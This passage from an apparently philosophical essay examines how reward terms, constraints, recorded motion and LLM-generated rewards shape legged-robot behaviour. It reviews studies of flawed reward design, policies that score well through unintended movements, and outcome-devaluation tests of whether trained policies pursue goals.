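But the reward alone didn't determine the gaits. Fu and colleagues trained on slightly uneven ground. When they trained on flat ground with the same reward, all ten runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. They also ended an episode if the body sank below 28 centimetres or tilted too far, and kept each joint's target within 0.4 radians of its angle in a standing pose (0.15 for the sideways hip joints). When they trained one policy for all speeds, it learned to walk and trot but never to bounce, even at speeds where trotting wasted energy. To get all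 three gaits from one policy, they had to use the separate policies as teachers before going back to training with the reward alone.

Varied ground had an even larger role in the DeepMind simulations described in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017). The reward mostly measured forward speed, with a small penalty on torque and a few terms for particular bodies, such as a bonus for keeping a humanoid upright. The courses contained hurdles, gaps, walls and low platforms. A two-legged walker confined to a vertical plane learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, while a four-legged body learned to turn and walk round walls. These actions needed no reward terms of their own because moving forward required them. The designers still influenced what the robots learned through their choice of obstacles,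 since the walker would not have needed to crouch on a course without platforms.

The humanoid's gait varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random seed. Some gaits scored worse than others, which suggests that training had got stuck in local optima. Others differed but scored the same, so the reward did not determine which of them the policy learned. Results also depended on which of two termination rules Heess and colleagues used, one based on the head's distance from the feet and the other on its distance from the ground.

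Later engineers kept the varied terrain more readily than the short reward. Fu and colleagues used uneven terrain instead of reward terms for lifting the feet. Seo and colleagues trained on rough terrain but also rewarded foot height, and Yu and colleagues combined varied terrain with a long list of reward terms. An ugly gait that is acceptable in simulation may damage a real humanoid. Fu and colleagues also allowed for extra penalties on hard landings on very rough terrain, to protect the robot, and noted that these penalties did not produce the irregular gaits it used there.

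### Constraints in place of weighted terms

Instead of shortening the reward, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, set it to zero. They stated the whole task as constraints, each of the form

E[g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …] ≥ 0

where g measures how well the robot meets the constraint at each step. Training then maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, much as with an ordinary reward, but the algorithm sets the weights. It raises the weight of any constraint that the robot violates and lowers it, to zero if necessary, when the robot has room to spare.

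The robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from various poses. The most important constraint applies only at the end, when the joints must match the upright pose to within a thousandth of a radian or metre. It does not specify how the robot gets there. The other constraints forbid falling down, touching the floor with the body, or swinging a leg faster than 2 radians per second, and require the body to be level at the end.

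Adding the constraints one after another gave these averages over ten runs:

| Constraints | Body contact (%) | Fastest leg swing (rad/s) | Final roll (degrees) | Final pitch (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and falling | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| + body contact | 0.1 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| + leg swing | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| + level body | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Each added constraint improved the quantity it targeted, as one would expect of a new layer. But a new constraint could also undo earlier gains. Constraining body contact nearly tripled the leg speed, and limiting leg speed then brought body contact back. With all five constraints, the body touched the floor slightly more often than before the contact constraint was added, although the difference may be noise.

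The designer now expresses intent by choosing constraints and their thresholds. A limit of 2 radians per second is meaningful on its own, unlike a reward weight, which means little without the other weights. Ishihara and colleagues still used a curriculum that started near the upright pose, and they ended an episode if a leg swung too fast. Their method succeeded where five hand-written rewards and two other constraint-based algorithms failed, but they don't claim that no reward could work. They expect difficulty with tasks that have no natural threshold, such as walking as fast as possible.

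### Recorded motion in place of style terms

Engineers can use recordings of people to specify a style of movement without describing it in a formula. The first stage of the method in *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) trains a humanoid to follow recorded human motion, including cartwheels, sprints and jumping spins. Its reward, which Seo and colleagues adopted, consists mainly of terms for following the recording, with a few light penalties. The same kind of formula could serve equally well for a dance or a walk, because the recording specifies the movement.

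Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, take this much further. Their reward has eight terms. Five compare the height, position, rotation and speeds of the robot's body with the recording, two are penalties, and one is a bonus for survival. They use 184,206 recordings, which total about 567 hours. Engineers choose the recordings and the eight control modes, which range from specifying only where the pelvis should go to specifying 14 body parts.

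A short tracking reward still involves decisions about behaviour. Zeng and colleagues' reward has no separate term for walking forward or marching on the spot, but it scores the robot's position in the room because the two behaviours can otherwise earn almost the same reward.

A recording or a drawn trajectory can also go straight into the controller. Ye, Li and colleagues (2023), in *From Knowing to Doing*, dropped the reward for imitation and added a reference motion directly to the robot's joint commands:

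joint command = reference motion + k × learned correction

The larger k is, the further the robot can depart from the reference. When the reference is a simple stepping motion, the learned correction keeps the robot balanced and moving at the right speed. The reference remains in the finished robot and acts on its joints at every moment. Switching it off would immediately stop the stepping motion it contributes, without any retraining. This makes the reference much closer to one of Brooks's layers than a reward term for the same motion would be, though the learned correction adds to the reference instead of overriding it.

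In the second stage of *BeyondMimic*, Liao and colleagues train a diffusion model, a network that generates movements by gradually refining random noise, on the skills from the first stage. While the robot operates, engineers can give the model a simple cost function, such as one for reaching a waypoint or avoiding an obstacle, to steer the generated movement towards a lower cost. The same model can therefore take on a new task without further training. Unlike the reward terms of an ordinary walking policy, this cost function helps select the robot's actions as it moves. It describes an outcome, while the manner of moving comes from the recordings.

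## Studies of people and language models writing rewards

An ablation can show what a reward term does in training, but not whether the person who wrote the term intended that effect. The argument's first premise depends on engineers being able to express their intentions in reward terms. Researchers have tested this ability in human experts and, more recently, in language models that write rewards as code.

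In their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto advise engineers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A designer who followed this advice would include only outcome terms in the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) quotes the advice and reports that experts seldom follow it.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

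Booth and colleagues asked 24 expert practitioners how they had designed their latest reward function, and 92 per cent reported using trial and error. They then watched 30 experts at work to see what this process produces. These experts came from four American research universities, and more than half were doctoral students.

The task used a version of Singh and colleagues' simulated animal, which could not eat while it was thirsty. On every step it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty, and its score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. Each expert had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The first twelve experts struggled on a grid of 36 squares, so the other 18 worked on a grid of 16.

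All the available algorithms could learn from a reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, but 97 per cent of the experts still shaped their rewards.

Booth and colleagues checked the experts' finished rewards by computing a nearly optimal policy for each without a learning algorithm, so weak learning could not cause a failure. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. Only 14 also did so when food and water were as far apart as possible. The other 16 rewards, or 53 per cent, did not encode the task.

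One of the failed rewards was this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The expert had reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty. But the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. In the smaller grid, the food can be up to nine steps away. At that distance, an animal that reaches the food before becoming thirsty earns about 2.7 points on the way and about 10 more while it eats. It then loses 9 points walking back hungry and thirsty. The trip takes about 28 steps and earns less than 4 points, while drinking for 28 steps earns about 8.

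Each number in the table is a reasonable judgment of a single moment in the animal's life. The mistake was to overlook that the algorithm adds these numbers up over time. Of the experts, 83 per cent chose numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate. A robot engineer who gives points for an upright torso or a lifted foot is also judging single moments, and could make the same mistake.

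The second failure was overfitting, in which a reward works well with one learning algorithm or setting and badly with others. Twenty-two experts tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout. Of these, 15 (68 per cent) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one expert's discarded reward kept the animal fed for about 138,000 of a million training steps, compared with about 1,000 for the final choice. The test used the standard algorithms in place of those the experts had chosen, so some experts may still have picked the best reward for their own setup.

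A larger experiment without human participants supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues trained a simple learner on 5,196 reward functions and ranked them by how well the animal fed itself. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). One reward gave −1 in three of the four conditions and 0.1 when the animal was neither hungry nor thirsty. With this reward, the animal stayed fed for roughly 94,000 of 400,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 13,000 at 0.99.

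The gridworld results show that a reward can fail to encode what its designer wants even when the designer is an expert, the task is tiny and every number was chosen for a sensible reason. We can't infer from them how often walking rewards fail in this way, because designing a humanoid's reward is very different from spending an hour on a gridworld. Robot engineers have more time and can see when a robot is dragging its feet, but they combine some twenty terms instead of choosing four numbers, and nobody can compute a humanoid's optimal policy to check the combined reward.

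### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

Published rewards had been tested more than the experts' one-hour attempts. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined 19 papers that trained cars by reinforcement learning and studied the rewards in ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could compare a drive in which the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total reward.

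This can easily happen when a reward gives points for progress. Suppose a full trip earns 100 points, a crash subtracts 20 and a parked car earns nothing. A car that crashes halfway then scores 50 − 20 = 30 points, more than the parked car. Raising the penalty to 150 corrects the order, because the crash then scores 50 − 150 = −100. But a car that completes half its trips and crashes midway through the rest now averages zero, so the reward ranks it equal to a parked car.

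Knox and colleagues used this point of indifference to measure how much risk each reward accepts. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The most cautious of them would still have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road safety is beside the point.)

The engineers surely did not want crashes, but one reason to keep the penalty small is that a large one can teach an unskilled learner to stay parked. In the example above, setting the acceptable crash rate at one in 10,000 trips would take a penalty of about a million points. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the car improves, much as Bohlinger and Peters' curriculum does for walking robots. A reader who treated the printed penalty as a specification rather than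 a training aid would badly misjudge how serious the engineers considered a crash.

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues wrote the reward as a weighted sum, then adjusted its weights or terms until the learned driving was satisfactory. This may explain why the survey found no catastrophic loopholes in the learned behaviour, such as cars that circle forever to collect progress points, since the researchers would have noticed them and changed the reward. The researchers therefore shaped the learned driving by rejecting rewards that gave unsatisfactory results, as well as by writing the rewards.

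### Handing trial and error to a language model

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated this cycle with GPT-4, at that time OpenAI's leading language model. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without any reward code. The source code tells it which quantities it can use, such as the positions of a robot hand's fingertips.
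2. It writes 16 reward functions as Python programs.
3. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each program that runs without errors.
4. A score supplied with the benchmark rates each trained policy, and the method keeps the reward that produced the best one.
5. GPT-4 receives that reward again, along with a record of how the score and each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

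Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, each lasting five rounds and trying up to 80 rewards. They tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot and compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Eureka's rewards did at least as well on all nine tasks from one benchmark and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks from another. Those 24 tasks make up 83 per cent of the total, the same share on which Ma and colleagues say that Eureka outperforms human experts, so their figure appears to include ties. The average improvement was 52 per cent on a normalized scale. With the help of a curriculum, a simulated five-fingered hand also learned to spin a pen.

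The comparison used algorithm settings that made the human rewards work well, which favoured those rewards. Eureka had an advantage too, because its search picked the winning reward with the same score later used in the comparison. The human designers may also have cared about things the score left out.

One reward that Ma and colleagues print, for turning an object in a simulated hand, shows what the revisions can do. GPT-4's first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the total, so the hand earned more points for keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced this with a term that is highest when the distance is zero. A further revision introduced a term named "angular velocity penalty". When the object's turning speed ω is above 0.5, the term subtracts

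0.2 × exp(−5(ω − 0.5))

and below 0.5 it subtracts nothing. At a speed of 0.6 the hand loses 0.12 points, and at 1.5 it loses about 0.001. The name suggests a penalty on fast spinning, but above the threshold the formula penalizes a slow spin far more than a fast one. Anyone who read only the names of the terms would get this one backwards.

### Whose intent a generated reward carries

In the object-turning example, GPT-4 chose the quantities in the reward, wrote the formulas and set the weights. The person who described the task asked only for an outcome, so ideas such as limiting the turning speed came from GPT-4. It presumably learned them from human writing about robots and rewards, so they reflect the habits of many engineers rather than the wishes of anyone connected with this robot.

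The person who wrote the benchmark score influenced which of GPT-4's 16 reward programs were kept in each round. On the two-handed tasks, the score recorded only success or failure and did not measure fingers or turning speeds. If the same 16 policies had been scored on energy use, a different reward might have been selected, even though GPT-4 had written the same terms.

Eureka addresses the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues, with a language model proposing the candidate rewards. Its selection can keep a term because it helps the learner, whatever GPT-4 or the user meant by it, as with Singh and colleagues' penalty on thirst. The odd penalty on turning speed may have survived for that reason, or because it did no harm.

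### What helps a search for rewards

Many variants of Eureka followed, each with its own tasks and training settings. The October 2026 paper *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark, BIRD, that runs such methods under the same conditions. It compares six of them on 21 simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, brushing a person's teeth and walking on two legs. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five of the methods tried 40 rewards per search, eight in each of five rounds. The sixth, CARD, tried only four.

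REvolve, a method that keeps several groups of rewards and creates new ones from the best, did best overall. It came first in three of the four groups of tasks and second to RDA on humanoids. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest by a clear margin. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than one would expect given that it had only a tenth as much training.

The researchers then switched on 30 individual design choices, one at a time, in three of the methods. Four clearly helped:

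- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward, rather than the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- judging candidates by success at the task
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work

The rest had small or uncertain effects. They included several attempts to convey intent more fully, such as giving the language model advice on reward engineering, breaking the task into subtasks, and having the model write the purpose of each reward beside the code. Uncertain effects may still be real, and the researchers kept the written statement of purpose in their own method, which later outperformed the methods it was compared with. But judging the trained robot by task success reliably improved the rewards, and describing intent at greater length did not.

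Later rounds of revision added less and less. The researchers think this is probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and the language model mainly adjusts the weights rather than changing the structure of the sum. As further evidence, they measured how far each round's best reward was from the *reference reward*, the hand-written reward that comes with the environment. The language model had not seen this reward. On their scale, 0 means two rewards have the same optimal policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. For the robot-arm tasks, three methods stayed at about 0.2 and a fourth at about 0.3. The distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10.

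This evidence for retuning is indirect, because a reward can change a good deal while staying equally far from the human reward. The first round's rewards were already much closer to the human ones than chance would predict. The language model may have arrived at similar terms by reasoning, or its training data may have included these public benchmarks. Rewards closer to the human ones did not produce better policies. The correlation between closeness and policy performance was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and 0.08 on a set of simpler simulated bodies.

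Selection alone worked well on the easier tasks. A test with Eureka compared generating 16 candidate rewards in a single round, with no feedback, to generating the same number over several rounds of revision. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, there was no visible difference. Revision helped on three of the harder tasks, where generating all 16 in a single round did worst.

Two other methods in the study differ only in how they rank candidates. One uses the benchmark's own measure, and the other uses an AI model that looks at 20 frames from a video of each robot. They came first and second overall, ahead of all six earlier methods. So a search can do well without a numerical score, as long as there is some way to recognize success.

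### High scores for the wrong behaviour

A benchmark score is itself a human attempt to write down what counts as success. To find out whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips of trained robots. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally, without knowing which method had produced the clip. Agreement between their completion ratings and the benchmark scores varied widely (1 would mean the same order):

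| Tasks | Clips | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm handling objects | 79 | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies | 41 | 0.57 |
| Care of a person | 70 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 67 | 0.26 |

The figure for care tasks is low partly because a camera can't show some things, such as whether a tool is touching the person. On the humanoid tasks, nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural. Some flailed instead of walking or crawling.

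The experiment had only two raters, and they were not impartial because they belonged to the team that ran it. They agreed well on whether a robot had completed its task (0.83) but less on whether it moved naturally (0.54). They disagreed little about the humanoids, though, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for those robots were the lowest score.

The researchers wondered whether the reward was sound and reinforcement learning had just found strange policies for it. To check, they wrote two movement programs by hand, one that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies. The fault was therefore in the reward, which people had written for walking and crawling but which also rewarded movements that were clearly neither.

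In a more worrying case, a simulated care robot whose task was to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, although at one moment it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, so its designers had considered force, but it still allowed a high score for an action that would cause severe pain.

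Such exploits weaken the argument that trained robots run on designed reflexes. Nobody designed the backward hop into the walking reward, so a policy that learned to hop from it would not be carrying out a designer's plan. But exploiting a reward doesn't show that a robot is pursuing the reward as a goal, since the hand-written hopping program earned a similar score without pursuing anything. A high score obtained in an unintended way shows that the reward differs from what the designer wanted, but not how the policy selects its actions.

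Exploits also spread through automated searches. If the reference reward used to select candidates rewards rocking in place, the search will favour any candidate whose policy learns to rock, even if that candidate's own terms describe walking more accurately. The BIRD researchers expect stronger searches to widen the gap between score and natural movement unless the searches also measure naturalness.

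### Selection by watching the robot

One response is to evaluate the robot's movement as well as its score during the search. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot told to trot. The robot might earn plenty of reward for forward motion without trotting, by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs.

One method trains a policy on each generated reward, films it from several angles and has a video model compare the film with the request. It stores the resulting description in a tree of past experiments, next to the reward that produced the movement. A language model playing three roles (one proposes changes, one criticizes them and one decides) then chooses an earlier reward to revise and a change to try. A fault visible only on film can therefore lead to a new or altered reward term in the next version.

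Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five older methods, all using the same language model to write rewards. For the five tasks that asked for a particular gait, they measured how well the feet followed the right pattern, together with speed or survival in some cases:

| Requested movement | Eureka | Best of the five older methods | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 79.6% | 79.6% | 86.8% |
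| Pace | 74.9% | 77.5% | 78.4% |
| Canter | 0.8% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| Sideways crawl, like a crab | 1.8% | 65.2% | 47.7% |
| Forward creep, like a spider | 1.0% | 54.4% | 35.5% |

ROOT was never far behind on the three gaits of the four-legged robot Go2, but another method clearly beat it on both crawling tasks. Yet people who watched pairs of videos preferred ROOT's crawls over the other methods'. Across the canter and the two crawls, they preferred ROOT in 51 to 63 per cent of comparisons, a modest advantage that is close to chance at the lower end. Their preference for ROOT's crawls still suggests that the foot-contact measure misses part of what people mean by crawling like a crab, including posture and style.

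Models also make mistakes when judging behavior. A panel of three video models gave one of the older methods 3.94 out of 5 for a trot whose measured accuracy was zero. Similar mistakes could mislead ROOT's search, which is guided by a video model.

Without access to past experiments, average accuracy on the canter and the two crawls fell from 51 to 11 per cent, and without the video descriptions as well it fell to 2 per cent. The researchers never removed the video descriptions alone, so how much they alone contribute to the full method is unknown. The accuracy figures come from repeated tests of one selected policy per method, not from repeated searches, which could have given different results.

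Sadikoglu and colleagues transferred the trotting policy to a physical Go2, where diagonal legs still moved together. Its rhythm was more regular than with the manufacturer's controller or a policy trained on a hand-written reward, although the manufacturer's controller synchronized each diagonal pair more closely. The user had asked for a trot in words and written none of the reward terms, but the requested gait was preserved through the generated terms, the film, the revisions and the transfer to the real robot.

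### When the model also chooses what the robot senses

A policy can respond only to the inputs it receives, so choosing those inputs is another way to design its behaviour. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had a language model write both the reward and the program that turns the simulator's data into the robot's observations. People supplied a description of the task and a measure of success. For a four-legged robot that was shoved, success meant staying up for 500 steps and remaining, on average, within 10 centimetres of its starting point. For a robot arm, it meant following a moving target with an average error below 2 centimetres.

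The search tried 30 pairs of reward and observation programs for each task. Jaswal and colleagues then retrained the best pair ten times. They also ran searches that could change only the reward or only the observations:

| Task | Both | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-room puzzle in a grid | 85% success | 4% or less when only the reward could change |
| Robot arm following a target | 45% success | About 70% when only the reward could change, and 0% when only the observations could |
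| Four-legged robot under shoves | 48% success | – |

In the puzzle, no reward made up for poorly organized observations. The arm already had the information it needed, but rewarding success alone gave it too little guidance. Changing both the observations and the reward was worse for the arm than changing only the reward, which Jaswal and colleagues attribute to needlessly complicated observations.

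An early reward for the four-legged robot gave points for returning to the starting position only in proportion to how upright the robot was. Putting balance before travel is sensible, and it resembles the order of Brooks's layers. The version later selected removed this condition, so the robot earned points for moving back even while it was unsteady, and success rose from 32 to 55 per cent. That version also added new observations, so the change in reward may not explain all of the improvement.

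Jaswal and colleagues also sampled 30 programs from the language model for each task, without selection or feedback. Those for the shoved robot succeeded 21.5 per cent of the time on average, and the best of them fell far short of the 55 per cent that the search had reached. Selecting the best result also overstates performance. On retraining, the search's result for the shoved robot fell from 55 to 48 per cent, and its result for the robot arm fell from 67 to 45 per cent.

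### Where the designer's intent ends up

Reward terms do carry some of the designer's intent. A penalty on torque lowers torque, and the terms that a language model writes for a trot can make a real robot trot. The first premise is safest for terms like these, where the formula measures what the designer cares about and an experiment confirms the effect. It is much less safe for reward tables in general, because a term may be there to help one algorithm learn, and its name may not match its formula.

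A designer can shape behaviour by selecting among trained robots, without describing the behaviour. Someone who trains 40 robots and keeps the one that walks best has influenced its gait without specifying how it should move its feet. This partly supports the argument's conclusion, since designers can control behaviour more closely than the reward terms suggest. But some of that control comes from selection, so the first premise, which is about the reward terms, doesn't account for all of it.

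Brooks also relied on selection when he tested and debugged his layers, but he could fix a failure directly. If his robot Allen drove into a chair, Brooks could find the module responsible and rewire it. An engineer whose trained policy makes a humanoid hop can only change the training conditions, train another policy and watch again.

When nobody writes a preference into the reward or selects for it, the outcome depends on the simulator, the algorithm and chance. The force on the patient's arm shows what can happen when a reward and its tests miss something the designers would certainly have wanted. No designer chose the form of such behaviour, though it may be as fixed as any reflex.

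## Tests of whether a trained policy pursues a goal

Whether a robot pursues a goal is a separate question from where its behavior came from. Even if engineers had settled everything a walking robot does, through reward terms, curricula and the choice of which trained policy to keep, the robot could still have goals. Evolution shaped the drives of animals, and a hungry rat still looks for another way to the food when its usual passage is blocked.

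A defender of the argument can reply that evolution favoured animals that left more offspring, however they moved, whereas an engineer writes a reward term for how high a foot should lift. On this view, engineers specify a movement rather than a drive, so they are designing a reflex.

This reply assumes that a prescribed movement leaves no room for a goal, which is false of people. A swimmer who has been drilled in every detail of a stroke can still use it to reach a drifting boat. The comparison with evolution is also loose. The essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out that people are born with few things to aim at, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback during their lives. Training a robot may therefore resemble an upbringing, in which teachers often prescribe movements, more than evolution.

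The reply also holds only if engineers specify the movement. One can check whether they do by looking at a robot that did something its engineers say they never asked for.

### ANYmal's trapped foot

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to cross rough ground without cameras, using only readings from its joints and a motion sensor. When a front foot caught on a 16.8-centimetre step, the robot lifted the foot higher on the next swing and got over. Its front feet rose no more than about 13 centimetres on flat ground, but one rose to 22.5 centimetres after catching on the step. Lee and colleagues call this a foot-trapping reflex and write that such reflexes "were not specified in any way during training".

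The paper's own description of the training suggests that claim is too strong. One of the seven reward terms gives points when a swinging foot is higher than the ground around it, although this term can add at most a fifth as much reward as moving in the commanded direction. One type of training terrain consisted of square blocks of random height, intended partly to trap the robot's feet. The engineers also wrote a generator that moves each foot up and down at a base rhythm of 1.25 cycles a second, taken from an older hand-designed controller. The network adjusts the rhythm and corrects the foot positions.

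Nobody programmed the connection between the collision and the higher step. It probably came from the two-stage training that Lee and colleagues used. In simulation, they first used the reward to train a teacher network that received the height of the ground around each foot, so it could lift a foot before touching a step. A second network, which runs on the robot, then learned to copy the teacher from joint and motion readings alone, without a reward. It could lift a foot as high as the teacher did only if its recent readings indicated a step, as they do when a foot catches on one.

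The response works in more situations than a typical hand-written reflex, which starts only after a signal that the foot has touched something. ANYmal also recovered when an obstacle hit it halfway up the shin. Its network takes the last two seconds of measurements as input, and versions given a shorter history could handle only lower steps.

The engineers had therefore specified much of the movement, but the robot learned its response to a trapped foot in training. That response belongs in the same cell of the earlier table as the man's reach for the old light switch, because it was learned and may be just as automatic. The case is evidence against calling the response designed, but not against calling it a reflex.

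### Making an outcome worthless

Psychologists had the same difficulty with rats that press a lever for food. A rat may press because it wants food and expects the lever to provide it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the press. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson distinguished these explanations by changing the food's value to the rats after training. A rat that presses to get food should press less once it no longer wants the food. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* credits them with the criterion that goal-directed actions vary with the value of their outcome. The surroundings trigger habits directly, so habits don't vary in this way.

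*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes an *outcome devaluation* test. Mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured liquid food. Before the test, each mouse had 45 minutes to drink either that flavour or a different one. The experimenters then counted how often the mouse pressed the lever, which no longer delivered anything. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned than after drinking the other. Fullness alone can't explain this, because the mice drank about as much of each.

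The lever has to deliver nothing during the test, or the animal could learn from the new results. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* gives the same reason for withholding feedback from human participants. It also reports five experiments in which longer practice failed to make people more habitual, although long training does produce habits in animals.

Other researchers did find people who kept responding after the devaluation, even with little training, and concluded that they had formed habits quickly. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these people still wanted the outcome. Those studies had devalued a food by having participants eat it until they were full, but a full person may want to earn snacks for later. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues trained 107 students for one or three days to earn two kinds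 of reward, then made one kind cost them money. Far fewer kept responding than in the food studies, and those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the new instructions. So persistence is evidence of habit only if the subject knows that the outcome has lost its value.

### Changing the reward or the command

The obvious way to run this test on a walking policy is to change the reward function after training. If an engineer made the weight on forward speed negative, so that every step forward lost points, the robot would still walk exactly as before, because the reward is not among the network's inputs.

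This result shows that the policy doesn't use the reward function to choose its actions, but it doesn't rule out that the policy has a goal, because the test has a more extreme form of the fault that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found in the food studies. The mouse can taste the food and feel full, whereas the robot gets no signal that moving forward has lost its value. Such a signal might not matter anyway. If the policy's goal were to move at the commanded speed, the reward would not be part of that goal, so losing the reward would give the policy no reason to slow down.

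The command is one of the policy's inputs, so if an operator raises the commanded speed from 0.5 to 1 metre per second, the robot speeds up without retraining. But a new command is more like a new cue than a devalued outcome. A rat could learn separate habits of pressing one lever when a light is on and another when a tone sounds. Similarly, engineers train walking policies on commands from the whole range they expect to use, so a policy has already learned a response to almost any command it will receive.

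Whether following a command counts as having a goal depends on how the policy uses the command. Someone else can supply the goal, as when a taxi passenger chooses the destination and the driver chooses the route. The command might act as a label that selects a practised gait, or as a target that the robot compares with its actual movement. Experimenters can test which by changing the conditions so that a gait no longer produces its usual movement.

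Lee and colleagues attached a 10-kilogram load to ANYmal, more than a fifth of the robot's weight, and commanded it to walk in eight directions. Their policy receives a direction but no speed, and it had never carried such a load in simulation. Its average heading error stayed within 10 degrees, as it did without the load, while an older hand-designed controller veered by about 30 degrees when walking sideways. The policy's network receives an estimate of the body's velocity, so it could detect drift and correct it. This is some evidence that the command works as a target.

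If having a target and correcting towards it is enough for a goal, then ANYmal has a goal, and so does a thermostat. But a goal-maximizer, as defined, chooses actions by comparing how well each is likely to work. A robot could hold a direction under load without doing this, by following a fixed rule that pushes harder to the left whenever it drifts to the right.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that ANYmal will walk off a cliff if someone commands it to. The robot has no cameras and therefore no information about the cliff, so walking off doesn't prove that it ignores consequences, just as it wouldn't for a person in complete darkness.

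*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a stricter criterion from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it learned that its actions now had different effects. Suppose someone rewires a robot's knee so that the signal for bending now straightens it. The trained network would presumably keep sending the old signals and fall over, unless its training had included faults of this kind. Retraining in a simulator with the rewired knee would produce a policy that walks. By this criterion, the training process is a better candidate for an agent than the network it produces.

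Some robots would respond to a proper devaluation. A cost function steers Liao and colleagues' humanoid as it moves. If engineers removed the value of reaching a waypoint from that function, the robot would no longer head for the waypoint.

### Agents and devices

Each of these tests depends on someone thinking of the right disturbance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to calculate from a record of behaviour how probable it is that a system is an agent. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires makes sense when this helps to predict what it does. In their scheme, a device description states how the system responds to each input, and an agent description states what the system is trying to achieve. An observer who starts with even odds then calculates

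P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the average probability that a list of agent descriptions gives to the observed actions, and D is the same for a list of device descriptions. (Both averages can give some descriptions more weight than others, for example the shorter ones.)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device description was a table that gave a move for every combination of the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it. Each agent description specified a balloon for the triangle to reach by the shortest route, with some allowance for mistakes. The figures below are the negative logarithms of D and A, so the lower number in each row indicates the better description.

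| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the magenta balloon the gap is 6.85, so the odds are about 940 to 1 (e^6.85) in favour of an agent. Although the trip to the blue balloon took nearly twice as long as necessary, it also counts as an agent's, because a simple table of responses would seldom reach that balloon.

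These results depend on the two lists. The triangle that turned at walls looks like a device partly because the list of goals included only reaching a balloon. If it had also included avoiding walls, the agent description would have done better. Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

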